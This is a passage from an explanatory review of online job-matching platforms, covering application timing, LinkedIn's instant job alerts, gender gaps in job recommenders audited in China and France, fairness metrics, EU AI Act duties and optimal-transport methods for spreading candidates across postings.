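LinkedIn's own figures are about as large. When the company announced instant notifications, VentureBeat reported product director Monica Lewis's claim that the first 25 applicants are up to three times more likely to land the job. In Well+Good's *These Easy LinkedIn Job-Search Tips*, another product director, Ada Yu, says applying within ten minutes of an alert gives candidates up to four times the chance of hearing back.

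Raw comparisons like Lewis's can show early applicants doing better even if timing makes no difference. Suppose one posting gets 10 applicants and another gets 100, and each employer hires one at random. The first 25 applicants at each posting add up to 35 people, who can expect 1.25 jobs between them, or 3.6% each. The remaining 75 people can expect 0.75 of a job, or 1% each. The early applicants do 3.6 times as well only because everyone at the smaller posting counts as early. The same effect may explain the link between early applications and job offers that ERE, a recruiting trade site, reported from data on 6,600 hires. Comparing applicants to the same posting, as Bhole and colleagues did, removes this problem, though stronger candidates may still apply first.

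Speed also matters less to some employers. On Dice, employers usually took postings down long before they filled the job, which Davis and Samaniego de la Parra read as a sign that employers first gather a pool of applicants and then choose among them. If so, applying on the first day is little better than applying on the fourth, as long as the posting is still up. In The Brink's *Looking for Jobs on Indeed or LinkedIn?*, Fradkin says there is no need to rush for a chief executive job, since the search may take half a year, but that the first few days counted for the jobs on Facebook, which many people could do.

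### Hiding the age of a posting

Candidates seem to know that early applications do better. Facebook normally marked job postings up to five days old as "New" and showed the age of older ones in days. When it hid this information, candidates sent 1.8% fewer applications, or about 67 fewer per 10,000 people.

Employers who already had few applicants bore most of that loss. According to *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, an abstract of the same research, applications to postings with few or no applicants fell by 4.8%. These postings normally received about a fifth of all applications, so they account for more than half of the total fall. Hiding a posting's age therefore made applications more concentrated. Bhole and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on how much candidates use age, because candidates could still guess it from other details, such as a posting's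 place in the list.

Two other groups did not see how old postings were but did see labels showing the number of applicants. Views and applications broadly fell in these groups too, so the labels did not make up for the missing age. Labels and ages seem to help people find different jobs. A candidate looking for new postings will miss a three-week-old one that nobody noticed. When Facebook showed both, the labels raised applications to older postings.

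### LinkedIn's instant notifications

LinkedIn's Instant Job Notifications alerts candidates to new postings so they don't have to find them themselves. Saint-Jacques and colleagues use it as the main example in their 2020 paper on measuring inequality in experiments. When an employer publishes a posting, the software looks for active job seekers who would suit it and notifies them within a few minutes, both on their phones and in the app.

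In LinkedIn's experiment, the feature increased the number of applications and the chance that an employer would respond to one. Engagement and applications became more evenly spread among members, as measured by the Atkinson index. Applications also became more evenly spread among postings, because some that used to get very few began to get more.

The feature also narrowed the gap between well-connected and poorly connected members. LinkedIn measures how varied a member's connections are, rather than how many they have, by calculating the share of possible pairs among their contacts who are *not* connected to each other. Someone with four contacts has six possible pairs. If the four are colleagues who are all connected to each other, the score is 0. If only one pair is connected, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. LinkedIn classes the bottom fifth of members as having low social capital and the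 top fifth as having high. Earlier research by Saint-Jacques and others found that people are more likely to change jobs when this score rises.

These are the published results:

| Measure | Published change |
|---|---|
| Job interactions | +8.96% |
| Engagement of poorly connected members | +6.72% |
| Engagement of well-connected members | +2.66% |

LinkedIn multiplied the real changes by a random number to keep them confidential. The number came from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a draw from a standard bell curve. It is always positive, so the direction of each reported change is right. But such a number is below 0.46 half the time and above 2.7 one time in ten, so a true rise of 20% or 3.3% could easily have been reported as 8.96%.

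If LinkedIn used a single random number for the whole table, as the wording suggests, the ratios between rows are still correct, and poorly connected members' engagement grew about two and a half times as fast as well-connected members'. The absolute gap may still not narrow. With these percentages, a poorly connected member who visits 10 times a month would gain 0.67 visits, while a well-connected member who visits 30 times would gain 0.80. The Atkinson index would still show less inequality because it depends only on proportions.

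Saint-Jacques and colleagues don't report how far inequality fell, among members or among postings. They also don't explain how they compared postings, given that postings receive applications from members with and without the feature. They have no figures on hires.

### Did it work because people hold back?

The paper gives two reasons for the results. One is that people with weaker networks are less likely to hear about a job from a contact or to get a referral. The results by network strength fit this, although an alert replaces only the tip-off, not the referral. According to Lewis, candidates with a referral are up to nine times as likely to get a job as those without one.

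The other reason is self-censorship. Saint-Jacques and colleagues argue that people tend not to apply once they see that a job already has applicants, and that some groups, such as women, are more likely to be put off this way. An alert reaches people while the number of applicants is still low.

The experiments with applicant counts support this only partly, at best. High counts discouraged people only slightly on Facebook and not noticeably in Gee's experiment on LinkedIn. Neither experiment showed that seeing the count discouraged women more than men.

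A reasonable reply is that the count experiments compared people who saw a number with people who didn't, and someone who sees no number may already assume there is a crowd. An alert about a job posted three minutes ago removes that worry. Facebook's experiment with posting ages fits this, since candidates who couldn't tell which postings were new sent fewer applications to uncrowded ones. So people probably apply more readily when they expect few rivals. But that doesn't show that women in particular do, and the paper has no results by gender for the notifications.

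The experiment also could not separate self-censorship from the other effects of a notification, which tells people about a job they might never have seen, picks one that suits them, and prompts them to act. In Lahore, a prompt alone raised applications nearly eightfold. Elsewhere in their paper, Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that notifications in general reduce inequality in engagement, because they bring the least active members back to the site. In one experiment, sending new members one or two notifications in their first week, encouraging them to build their network, also reduced inequality. Neither result involved applicant counts.

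LinkedIn could test the explanation by sending the same alert to random groups after five minutes, one day or three days, and showing the applicant count to half of each group. If seeing many applicants puts people off, the later alerts should work less well, mainly for those shown a high count. If people mostly need a prompt, the delay should matter much less.

### Who gets the alert?

LinkedIn's software decides who hears first. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, describe how an older version of it worked. For each pairing of a candidate with a posting, it predicted an outcome worth 0 if the candidate would not apply, 1 if they would apply and get a recruiter's attention, and α if they would apply and get none. The value of α is between 0 and 1, and LinkedIn keeps it secret. If *a* is the chance that the candidate applies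 and *r* is the chance that an application gets attention, the score is

s = a × [r + α(1 − r)]

Everyone whose score was above a common threshold got an alert. This rule can leave out people who hesitate to apply. Suppose α is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.03. A candidate with a 10% chance of applying and a 30% chance of getting a recruiter's attention scores 0.044 and gets the alert. A candidate with a 3% chance of applying and an 80% chance of getting a recruiter's attention scores 0.025 and doesn't. The rule also doesn't limit how many people hear about one posting, so a job that suits thousands of members could trigger thousands of alerts at once.

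Yu and Saint-Jacques checked whether the software treated men and women alike. They looked at people just above the threshold, because average results can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same standard. Among people with the same score, men had better outcomes than women, which the researchers took to mean that the software scored men too low. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) reached the same conclusion from the same system's rankings. Correcting the scores would have sent more alerts to men and fewer to women, and raised the total outcome by almost 1%. LinkedIn says it can now measure and reduce such biases.

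This correction may well be unfair to women. The "outcome" includes whether a person applied and whether a recruiter paid attention, so men could do better because they apply more readily or because recruiters favour them. Yu and Saint-Jacques deliberately leave human bias out of their measure, to isolate what the algorithm adds. Under their measure, a capable woman who is less likely to apply counts as less qualified for the alert. If qualified women do hold back, the correction would take alerts away from some of the people the alerts were supposed to help.

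### Who can't be first?

*Making Talk Cheap* points out that employers on online labour platforms never read many of the applications they receive. Suppose a posting gets 60 applications and the employer reads only the first 20. If applications arrive in random order, each has a 33% chance of being read. Now suppose ten of the 60 applicants get an alert and apply immediately. The employer reads all ten of their applications, and the other 50 applicants compete for the remaining ten places, so their chance falls to 20%. If all 60 get the alert and respond equally fast, everyone's chance is 33% again.

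The last to apply will include people who have turned notifications off, can't use a phone on shift, share a phone, or are looking after children. None of this affects how well they would do the job. The delay may matter most for lower-paid work. Fradkin thinks speed counts for jobs that many people can do, and many applicants for those jobs work in shops, kitchens and warehouses, where they can't answer an alert within ten minutes.

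Many alerts are slower. USAJOBS, the US government's job site, emails new postings daily, weekly or monthly for up to ten saved searches, according to its *Create a job alert to get new jobs emailed to you*. LinkedIn's ordinary job alerts are also daily or weekly, and candidates have to switch them on, as LoopCV's *How to Set Up Job Alerts on LinkedIn* explains.

Switching from weekly to daily emails may matter more than switching from daily to instant ones. Many postings on Dice lasted only two or three days, and a weekly email would miss a three-day posting four times out of seven. A daily email would arrive half a day after publication on average, when a typical Dice posting had about one applicant. That delay matters for the busiest postings. If a posting gets 100 applications on its first day, someone who hears about it twelve hours late could have 50 applicants ahead of them.

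Candidates can now try to close that gap themselves. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Yan, chief executive of the job-search company Simplify, used to spend two to three hours a day refreshing job boards. He then found a LinkedIn filter for postings from the last hour, and credits it with offers from Meta and Google. FindMeJobs sells an agent that watches for new postings around the clock and sends alerts through Telegram, and LoopCV sells software that applies on the candidate's behalf. In *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in June that LinkedIn's paying members can have AI fill in applications and add cover letters for suitable roles.

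Tools that watch for jobs and apply automatically could help a warehouse worker who can't look at a phone until the evening. But if the tools cost money, the places at the front of the queue go to people who can pay. If everybody has them, nobody moves up the queue, and employers receive the applications sooner.

A platform can also reduce the need to hurry. Fortune (2025) reported in February that LinkedIn was testing labels that show which postings employers are actively reviewing. Someone who finds a five-day-old posting on a Sunday would then know whether it was still worth applying, instead of guessing from its age. Employers can go further by setting a closing date and not choosing anyone before it. If the café always waited for all twenty applicants, each would have a 5% chance, whether they applied in the first minute or on the last day. But the café would go longer without a barista,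 and its best applicant might take another job in the meantime.

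## Are men and women shown the same jobs?

On LinkedIn, women viewed about as many postings as men but applied to fewer. The number of views doesn't show whether men and women saw the same postings. If a recommender shows women more assistant jobs and men more manager jobs, their applications will differ even if both would choose the same jobs from the same list. Anyone looking only at the applications would then mistake the recommender's effect for a difference in the candidates' preferences.

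### Identical profiles on Chinese job boards

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested whether men and women are shown the same jobs on China's four largest job boards, which together have more than 100 million active job seekers a month. They created 2,240 fictitious candidates in pairs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, experience and current pay, and wanted the same type of job in the same city. The two differed only in their names and in the gender field, which all four boards require.

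Each pair logged in at the same time, and the researchers recorded the jobs at the top of both lists. The candidates logged in again three times at two-week intervals. Each time, they applied for their top ten jobs and refreshed the page to get ten more. Two weeks later they logged in once more, and the researchers recorded only how often recruiters had viewed each profile. The experiment ran from July 2020 to April 2021 and collected about 80 recommendations per candidate.

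Out of every 100 jobs recommended to a candidate, 87.6 also went to the other member of the pair and 12.4 did not. The differing share ranged from 8% to 16% across the four boards. This table compares the women's jobs with the men's:

| | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All jobs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower for women | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
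| Employer has at least 1,000 staff | About 8% less often | 1% less often |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

Across all the jobs, the gap in advertised pay between those shown to men and those shown to women was about 390 yuan a year, and the average advertised pay was 206,000 yuan. The postings shown to women were no older than those shown to men, so the boards were not showing women jobs later.

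The wording of the postings differed much more than the pay. Zhang and Kuhn scored each of the 172 most common words and phrases in the postings from 0 to 4 for how stereotypically female it was, based on how many of four sources agreed: word lists from earlier research, an English-language survey, a Chinese survey and ChatGPT. They scored male stereotypes the same way. Postings shown only to women more often mentioned patience, administrative tasks, maternity leave, regular hours, and the applicant's face or figure. Postings shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, decision-making, night work and long-distance travel.

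The gaps are probably small partly because both candidates asked for the same narrow type of job, which left the boards little room to steer women into a different occupation. Real women and men also have different work histories, which could widen the gaps. The candidates were in four big cities and earned about twice the average urban wage.

### How the boards produced the gap

Zhang and Kuhn used timing to separate the possible causes. At the first login, the candidates had not clicked on anything and no recruiter had seen their profiles, so the boards could use only what was in the profiles. The women's lists already had more stereotypically female wording, fewer jobs at large firms and fewer jobs requiring long experience. Most of these gaps were about as large as in the experiment as a whole, although the pay gap was not statistically significant in the first lists alone.

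Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards must have used the candidates' declared gender, which China allows. They think the software is unlikely to have inferred gender from names instead, because the profiles already stated it.

Recruiters may have added to the differences. During the two weeks after the first login, when recruiters could search for the profiles, the share of the top ten jobs that differed rose from 9.7% to 12.2%. Pairs whose profiles recruiters viewed more often also had less similar lists. This link is only suggestive, because an occupation with many openings might both attract more recruiters and give the software more jobs to choose from.

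After the candidates had kept applying to the recommended jobs, 17.6% of the jobs in the last set of recommendations differed between men and women. The gap in female wording across all the jobs shown grew from about 0.04 standard deviations to 0.10. Most of the later growth seems to come from more jobs differing, not from stronger stereotypes in them. In an earlier version of the study, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) reported that the gap among the differing jobs rose from 0.45 to 0.58 in the first two weeks and then stayed about the same.

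The experiment had no pairs of identical men or identical women, so the 12.4% may include differences unrelated to gender. Even identical candidates can be shown different jobs, because new jobs arrive constantly and some boards deliberately spread similar candidates across postings. *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a 2026 study of language models, illustrates the problem with a small check in which GPT-4o-mini suggested job titles for matched male and female CVs. The overlap between the two lists was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.52 when the model received the same CV twice. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pay and wording gaps on the Chinese boards, because random differences should favour neither gender on average.

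### A French recommender without gender data

Removing the gender field would probably have closed much of the gap within the Chinese pairs, because little else differed. Removing it does less for real candidates, whose other details often reveal their gender. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) audited MUSE, a recommender they built with the French public employment service. MUSE learned from past hires in one region and did not use gender as an input. The service was not using MUSE to advise candidates at the time of the audit.

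Bied and colleagues compared MUSE's top recommendations for all 358,682 candidates registered in one week of 2022. The jobs recommended to women paid 2.3% less than those recommended to men and involved 2.9 fewer hours a week. They were also far less likely to be in mostly male occupations, meaning those where women make up less than 20% of the people looking for work.

Some of this reflects what people asked for. To allow for that, the researchers first dropped candidates whose gender was almost certain from details such as education and desired occupation, since they had no good counterpart of the other gender. Then they estimated the remaining gap τ from

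Y − m(Z) = τ × (G − p(Z)) + error

Y is a feature of the recommended job, such as its pay. G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and Z is the candidate's search criteria and qualifications. One model predicts Y from Z, giving m(Z), and another predicts the chance that the candidate is a woman, giving p(Z). When Y is pay, τ is negative if women are recommended lower-paid jobs than Z predicts.

| Women's top job compared with men's | All candidates | Comparable candidates | Same, after allowing for criteria and qualifications |
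|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| In a mostly male occupation | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |
| Permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |

Most of the gap disappears in the last column, but the gap may still be unfair, because the criteria include the pay a candidate asks for. A woman who asks for less because she expects employers to offer her less gets lower-paid recommendations, and the calculation counts these as her preference.

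Bied and colleagues also compared MUSE's suggestions with the jobs people got and applied for. Among those who found work, women's jobs paid 1.0% less than those of men with similar criteria, while the gap in MUSE's suggestions to the same people was 0.5%. Women were 14 percentage points less likely to be hired into mostly male occupations, while the gap in the suggestions was 6 points. Comparing the suggestions with job applications gave similar results. The researchers conclude that MUSE reflects existing differences without making them bigger.

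Distance is an exception to the match between recommendations and applications. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than similar men did, but MUSE recommended jobs slightly farther away. Treating men and women alike on distance may not have suited many of the women.

The comparison also can't show what would happen over time, because candidates weren't yet getting MUSE's suggestions. If candidates began following the suggestions, the next round of training data would reflect them too.

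### What did removing gender information cost?

Bied and colleagues then tried to make MUSE's recommendations independent of gender. They added a second neural network, which tried to guess a candidate's gender from the information MUSE used to score each job. Training minimised

error in predicting hires − λ × error in guessing gender

so MUSE improved its total by making the second network's guesses worse. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding gender.

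The researchers measured performance by checking whether the job a person really got was among MUSE's top 20 suggestions. Out of every 1,000 people hired, the figures were:

| | Original MUSE | λ = 0.001 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the top 20, everyone | 351 | 346 | 335 |
| Women | 366 | 360 | 348 |
| Men | 333 | 330 | 320 |
| Pay gap before allowing for criteria | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gap in mostly male occupations | 24 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |

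The weakest setting for hiding gender removed nearly all of the pay gap and reduced successful suggestions by five per 1,000 hires. At that setting, the second network could still predict gender correctly 85% of the time, compared with 53% at the strongest setting, which is close to chance. The strongest setting reduced successful suggestions by 16 per 1,000 hires, with women losing more than men, and barely changed the gaps any further.

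Some of the lost accuracy may come from how accuracy is measured. If a woman took a clerical job because nobody showed her a technical one, a system that now recommends the technical job scores worse. Only a live trial could show whether she would apply. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method on 12 million postings and 900,000 CVs, and the pay gap in the recommendations disappeared. That study had no live trial either, so it isn't known whether candidates would have wanted the new suggestions.

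### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

The Chinese audit tests counterfactual fairness, meaning whether a recommendation would stay the same if the candidate's gender were flipped (*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, 2026). The French audit compares groups of real people, and two common definitions of fairness can lead to opposite conclusions about such groups.

For a single posting, *demographic parity* requires that

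P(shown | woman) = P(shown | man)

*Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

P(shown | qualified woman) = P(shown | qualified man)

Suppose 100 women and 100 men are looking for work, and 20 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified electricians. A recommender could show an electrician's job to them in these ways:

| | Women shown the job | Men shown the job | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
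|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the qualified people | 10 | 25 | No (10% and 25%) | Yes (50% each) |
| 25 of each, qualified people first | 25 | 25 | Yes | No (100% and 50%) |
| 25 of each, including half of the qualified people | 25 | 25 | Yes | Yes |

The last row meets both definitions, but 15 of the 25 women can't do the job. Whenever the groups differ in qualifications like this, meeting both definitions means showing the job to some unqualified women, unless no qualified person sees it.

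A common test of demographic parity for recommenders compares the average pay of the jobs on whole lists. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* warns that this ignores whether the jobs suit the people who see them. Showing a cleaner surgeons' jobs, for example, would raise the average pay on the cleaner's list. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) proposes requiring only that average pay be similar between groups, which allows the groups' jobs to differ in other ways, such as schedules or commuting.

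If getting hired counts as being qualified, the top-20 figures for MUSE are a rough test of equal opportunity. MUSE put the right job in its top 20 for 36.6% of the women and 33.3% of the men, so it did slightly better for women, though it recommended them lower-paid jobs. The test leaves out qualified women whom employers unfairly rejected, because it only includes people who were hired.

Averages can also hide gaps within types of job, as *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) points out. Suppose women see 80% of the office jobs that suit them and 20% of the technical ones, and men see the reverse. If each group is suited to as many office jobs as technical ones, both groups see 50% of their suitable jobs overall, but a woman who wants technical work is much worse off than a man who wants it.

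The acceptable size of a gap is partly a matter of convention. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe the American "80% rule", under which the lower group's rate should be at least 80% of the higher group's. They caution that it is a rule of thumb and may not suit Europe. The ratio in the table's first row is 40%, far below that threshold, even though equally qualified people have equal chances.

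### An even spread can still be unequal

Neither definition covers how evenly the platform spreads candidates across postings. As the example of fifty women and fifty men showed, a platform can spread candidates evenly and still have a gender gap, and showing men and women identical lists can leave most postings unseen. A platform can avoid both problems, but only if it checks for both. Suppose two women and two men are equally qualified for four jobs that pay €20,000, €22,000, €24,000 and €26,000, and each person sees one job.

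If the women see the two lowest-paid jobs and the men see the other two, the Gini coefficient of exposure is 0, but the women's jobs pay 16% less on average. If the women instead see the jobs at €20,000 and €26,000 and the men see the other two, the Gini is still 0 and the pay gap disappears. Every posting gets the same exposure either way, so the platform can't use the Gini to tell the two arrangements apart.

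Spreading applicants across jobs also makes an audit like the Chinese one harder to interpret. Two identical men would get different lists, and so would a man and a woman who were otherwise identical. Men's and women's lists could therefore have few jobs in common even if the platform treated both genders fairly.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that place targeted job ads. High-risk systems remain legal, but companies must assess and reduce their risks and provide for human oversight. The European Commission (2026) explains in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that targeted advertising matters because it affects who finds out about a job. Under the draft, systems that target job ads by profiling people are always high-risk, while those that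 place ads only by the content of a web page are not. A platform that ranks freelancers for customers also counts as high-risk.

A job board's ordinary recommendations are harder to classify, but the reasoning about advertisements seems to apply to them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a law firm's summary, the draft's test is whether the AI meaningfully shapes access to roles. A recommender that decides which postings a candidate sees arguably does.

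An amendment moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment also widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. This could matter for audits, since a company that keeps no record of gender can't easily compare what women and men see. The French researchers could make this comparison only because the employment service had recorded each candidate's gender, even though MUSE didn't use it.

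## Can an algorithm spread candidates out without sending them to poor matches?

A platform could spread candidates evenly by handing out postings at random, but most people would then see jobs they can't get. To do better, it has to weigh how well each candidate suits a job against how many people see that job. The table gives an example with three candidates and three jobs with one position each. It shows each candidate's chance of getting each job if nobody else applies.

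| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Candidate B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Candidate C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

All three candidates have their best chance at job 1, so a recommender that scores one candidate at a time sends them all there. The employer can hire only one, and jobs 2 and 3 get no applicants. Suppose the employer tries the strongest candidate first and moves to the next only if that candidate isn't hired. A then has a 0.9 chance of being hired, B has 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and C has 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014, for a total of 0.994 expected hires.

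There are six ways to give each candidate a different job. The best one sends A to job 2, B to job 1 and C to job 3, for 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9 expected hires. Letting A choose first, then B, then C gives only 1.7, because A takes job 1 and B is left with a 0.5 chance. Moving A to job 2 lowers A's chance only a little and raises B's from 0.5 to 0.8.

Expected hires nearly double, and B and C are far better off. But A's chance of being hired falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and A could fairly complain that the platform withheld the best job on the site.

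### Marking popular postings down

*LiJAR* describes a system LinkedIn had in 2017 for spreading out applications. It forecast how many applications each posting would have by its expiry date, then promoted postings heading for too few and demoted those heading for too many. A forecast is more useful than a running count because 20 applications on a posting's first day suggest a higher final total than 20 after three weeks. When LinkedIn used the system on its live site, engagement with underserved postings rose by 6.5%, and the total number of applications did not change. Neither figure measures whether the redirected applications led to jobs.

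Marking postings up or down is a blunt tool, since it doesn't single out which candidates should go elsewhere. With the right markdowns, though, it can produce the best assignment. Suppose the platform subtracts 0.45 from everyone's score for job 1 and 0.25 from everyone's score for job 2:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| Candidate B | **0.35** | 0.25 | 0.30 |
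| Candidate C | 0.25 | −0.05 | **0.30** |

Each candidate now has a different top job, and the expected total is 1.9 hires. The markdowns move A off job 1 because job 2 is nearly as good for A, but B stays because B's alternatives are much worse.

The size of the markdown matters. If the platform takes only 0.2 off job 1 and nothing off job 2, A moves but B and C both stay at job 1. If it takes 0.6 off job 1, A and B both go to job 2 and nobody sees job 1. A real board has thousands of postings that come and go, so the right markdowns keep changing.

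### Assigning everyone at once

*Optimal transport* calculates the markdowns for all postings together. It is a mathematical method for assigning one set of things to another with the least total mismatch, under limits on how much each may receive. Bied, Perennes and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-Avoiding Job Recommendation with Optimal Transport*, used it in a system called CAROT and tested the system on data from the French public employment service.

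CAROT works in two steps. The first is to train an ordinary recommender and convert its scores into a cost C for each pairing of a candidate *i* and a posting *j*, where a better match has a lower cost. The second is to find a plan γ, in which γᵢⱼ is the share of all recommendations that pairs candidate *i* with posting *j*. The plan should make this total as small as possible:

Σ γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σ γᵢⱼ log γᵢⱼ

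With *n* candidates and *m* postings, each candidate's shares must add up to 1/n and each posting's to 1/m, so every candidate gets equal attention and every posting gets equal exposure. The platform can raise a posting's total in proportion to its number of positions. CAROT then ranks the postings for each candidate by their shares in the plan.

The first sum is the cost of the matches. The second is a smoothing term, and ε sets its strength. The researchers needed it mainly for speed, because their test had 110,000 job seekers and 14,200 postings, or more than 1.5 billion possible pairs. With smoothing, the solution always has the form

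γᵢⱼ = αᵢ × exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) × βⱼ

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the α and β values by rescaling every candidate's shares to the right total, then every posting's, and repeating until both sets of totals are right. This took about a minute or less for most values of ε, and five to nine minutes for the smallest.

The formula also shows that the method is similar to marking postings down. When CAROT ranks postings for one candidate, αᵢ is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect the order. The ranking depends only on the cost of each match and βⱼ, which is the same for every candidate. So βⱼ acts as a markdown or bonus for the posting, although the algorithm computes it from everyone's scores instead of a forecast.

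### Why more smoothing can mean more crowding

Bied and colleagues found that more smoothing increased crowding, even though the smoothing term spreads each candidate's shares over more postings.

The three candidates show how this can happen. If the cost of each match is minus the chance of getting the job and ε is 1, the plan divides each candidate's recommendations like this:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
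|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 33.5% | **40.4%** | 26.1% |
| Candidate B | 32.9% | 32.5% | **34.7%** |
| Candidate C | 33.6% | 27.2% | **39.2%** |

Every column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the plan gives each job the same total share. But if the platform shows each person only the job with their largest share, B and C both see job 3 and nobody sees job 1. This happens because heavy smoothing makes each person's shares nearly equal, so a tiny difference decides which job they see. With ε at 0.01, the plan gives each candidate a share of about 99% or more for their job in the best assignment, so the problem disappears.

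Bied and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 simulated markets, each with 30 candidates and ten jobs. On a scale where −1 means a perfectly even spread, recommendations averaged −0.996 with light smoothing and −0.94 with heavy smoothing.

In their test on logistics jobs in the Paris region, they checked where each method ranked the job that a person actually got in November 2018. There were only about 450 such hires. The CAROT column is for a version with ε at 0.1:

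| | Plain recommender | CAROT |
|---|---|---|
| Job was the top recommendation | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Job was in the top 10 | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Job was in the top 100 | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Postings in at least one person's top 10 | 25.2% | 41.2% |

The researchers call the loss of accuracy moderate, which is fair for lists of 100. But few people read that far, and for lists of ten, the share containing the right job fell by half. Spreading people out is easy if accuracy doesn't matter. Random lists of ten reached every posting but contained the right job only 0.2% of the time.

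### Better predictions, bigger crowds

This measure counts only whether the list contains the job a person got. It doesn't account for competition from other candidates, which is the reason for spreading people out. *Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues, 2021) estimated how a candidate's chances change once rivals are included, using data on 60,299 job seekers and 18,873 transport and logistics postings in the Rhône-Alpes region of France.

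Their recommender predicted hires much better than a weighted checklist. Across all sectors, it put the right job in the top 100 for about 57% of people who found work, compared with about 5% for the checklist. It also made crowding worse. If everyone saw only their best prospect, fewer than a tenth of the postings would be shown to anyone, although there were three times as many job seekers as postings. The recommendations were also more concentrated than the contacts between job seekers and employers that the service had recorded, with 5% of postings receiving 60% of the recommendations.

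To see what this does to people's chances, the researchers assumed that everyone applies for their top recommendation and that the employer considers applicants from the strongest down. A candidate's chance is then their own chance *p* times the probability that every stronger rival *r* falls through:

p × Π (1 − pᵣ)

They compared the plain recommender with two ways of using a transport plan. One shows each candidate the posting with the largest share in the plan. The other picks a posting at random, using the shares as probabilities. The figures are medians:

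| | Best prospect for each person | Largest share in the plan | Random pick from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals for the same posting | 229 | 29 | 3 |
| Chance of a hire, ignoring rivals | 5.6% | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Chance of a hire, with rivals | 0.1% or less | 2.4% | 1.1% |

Alfonso Naya and colleagues give two figures for the bottom-left cell, 1 in 1,000 in the text and 1 in 10,000 in a table. The smaller figure looks right, because the median candidate has about 90 stronger rivals, and if each has a 6.5% chance, the formula gives about 1.3 in 10,000.

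Taking the largest share in the plan works best for the median candidate, who gives up less than one percentage point of apparent chance and ends up with far better odds. The random pick is better for candidates with the worst odds. At the 10th percentile, a candidate has a 0.5% chance with the random pick and a 0.2% chance with the largest share. Choosing between the two methods means deciding how much to favour the worst-off, a judgement that is explicit in the Atkinson index.

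The random pick does worse in the middle because equal exposure requires the plan to send every posting its full share of people, even a posting for which nobody has more than a 1% chance. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied and colleagues suggest limiting how often a posting can be recommended, which would reduce crowding without requiring the system to send anyone to a hopeless job. Sekiya and colleagues likewise argue for upper limits on the exposure of popular shift templates on Timee.

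Employers gain less than candidates from the largest-share method. About 80% of postings still received almost no recommendations with it, compared with more than 90% under the plain recommender.

At every point from the worst odds to the best, the chances were higher with the largest-share method than with the plain recommender. But someone who was the strongest applicant for their best job, like candidate A, still loses when the plan moves them. Alfonso Naya and colleagues warn that such losses could be an obstacle to using the method.

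### Jobs people can get but don't want

A match can also be poor because the candidate doesn't want the job. The same study used the weighted checklist as a preference score, from 0 to 1. Switching from the posting with the highest preference score to the one with the best hiring prospects raised the chance of a hire by about four percentage points but lowered the preference score by 0.38 on average, usually because the pay was lower or the contract shorter than the person had asked for. Women, more experienced people and those who couldn't travel far lost the most.

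Most of this loss was avoidable. When the researchers ranked postings by hiring chance multiplied by preference score, the hiring chance still rose by about 3.3 points, while the preference score fell by only 0.07. A given person has a similar chance of being hired for many postings, so an algorithm can pick one the person would like.

The reported gains come from running optimal transport on hiring chances alone, so they don't measure how much candidates would like the jobs. A platform could run the same calculation on each candidate's hiring chance multiplied by their rating of the job. In the three-candidate example, suppose A wants to avoid job 2 and rates it 0.2, while all other ratings are 1. The value of sending A to job 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.16, and the best assignment becomes A to job 1, B to job 2 and C to job 3. This gives 1.7 expected hires, 0.2 fewer than before. A's chance of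 being hired rises from 0.8 to 0.9, B's falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and C's stays the same.

### Building the spread into training

CAROT adjusts the scores after training. *ReCon*, by Mashayekhi and colleagues, builds the adjustment into the training itself. The software minimises

(the recommender's usual penalty) + λ × (the transport penalty)

where λ sets how much the spread matters. The transport penalty uses the same kind of plan as CAROT. If *p* is the recommender's score for a pairing, between 0 and 1, and *f* is its weight in the plan, each pairing adds

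−f × ln(p) − (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)

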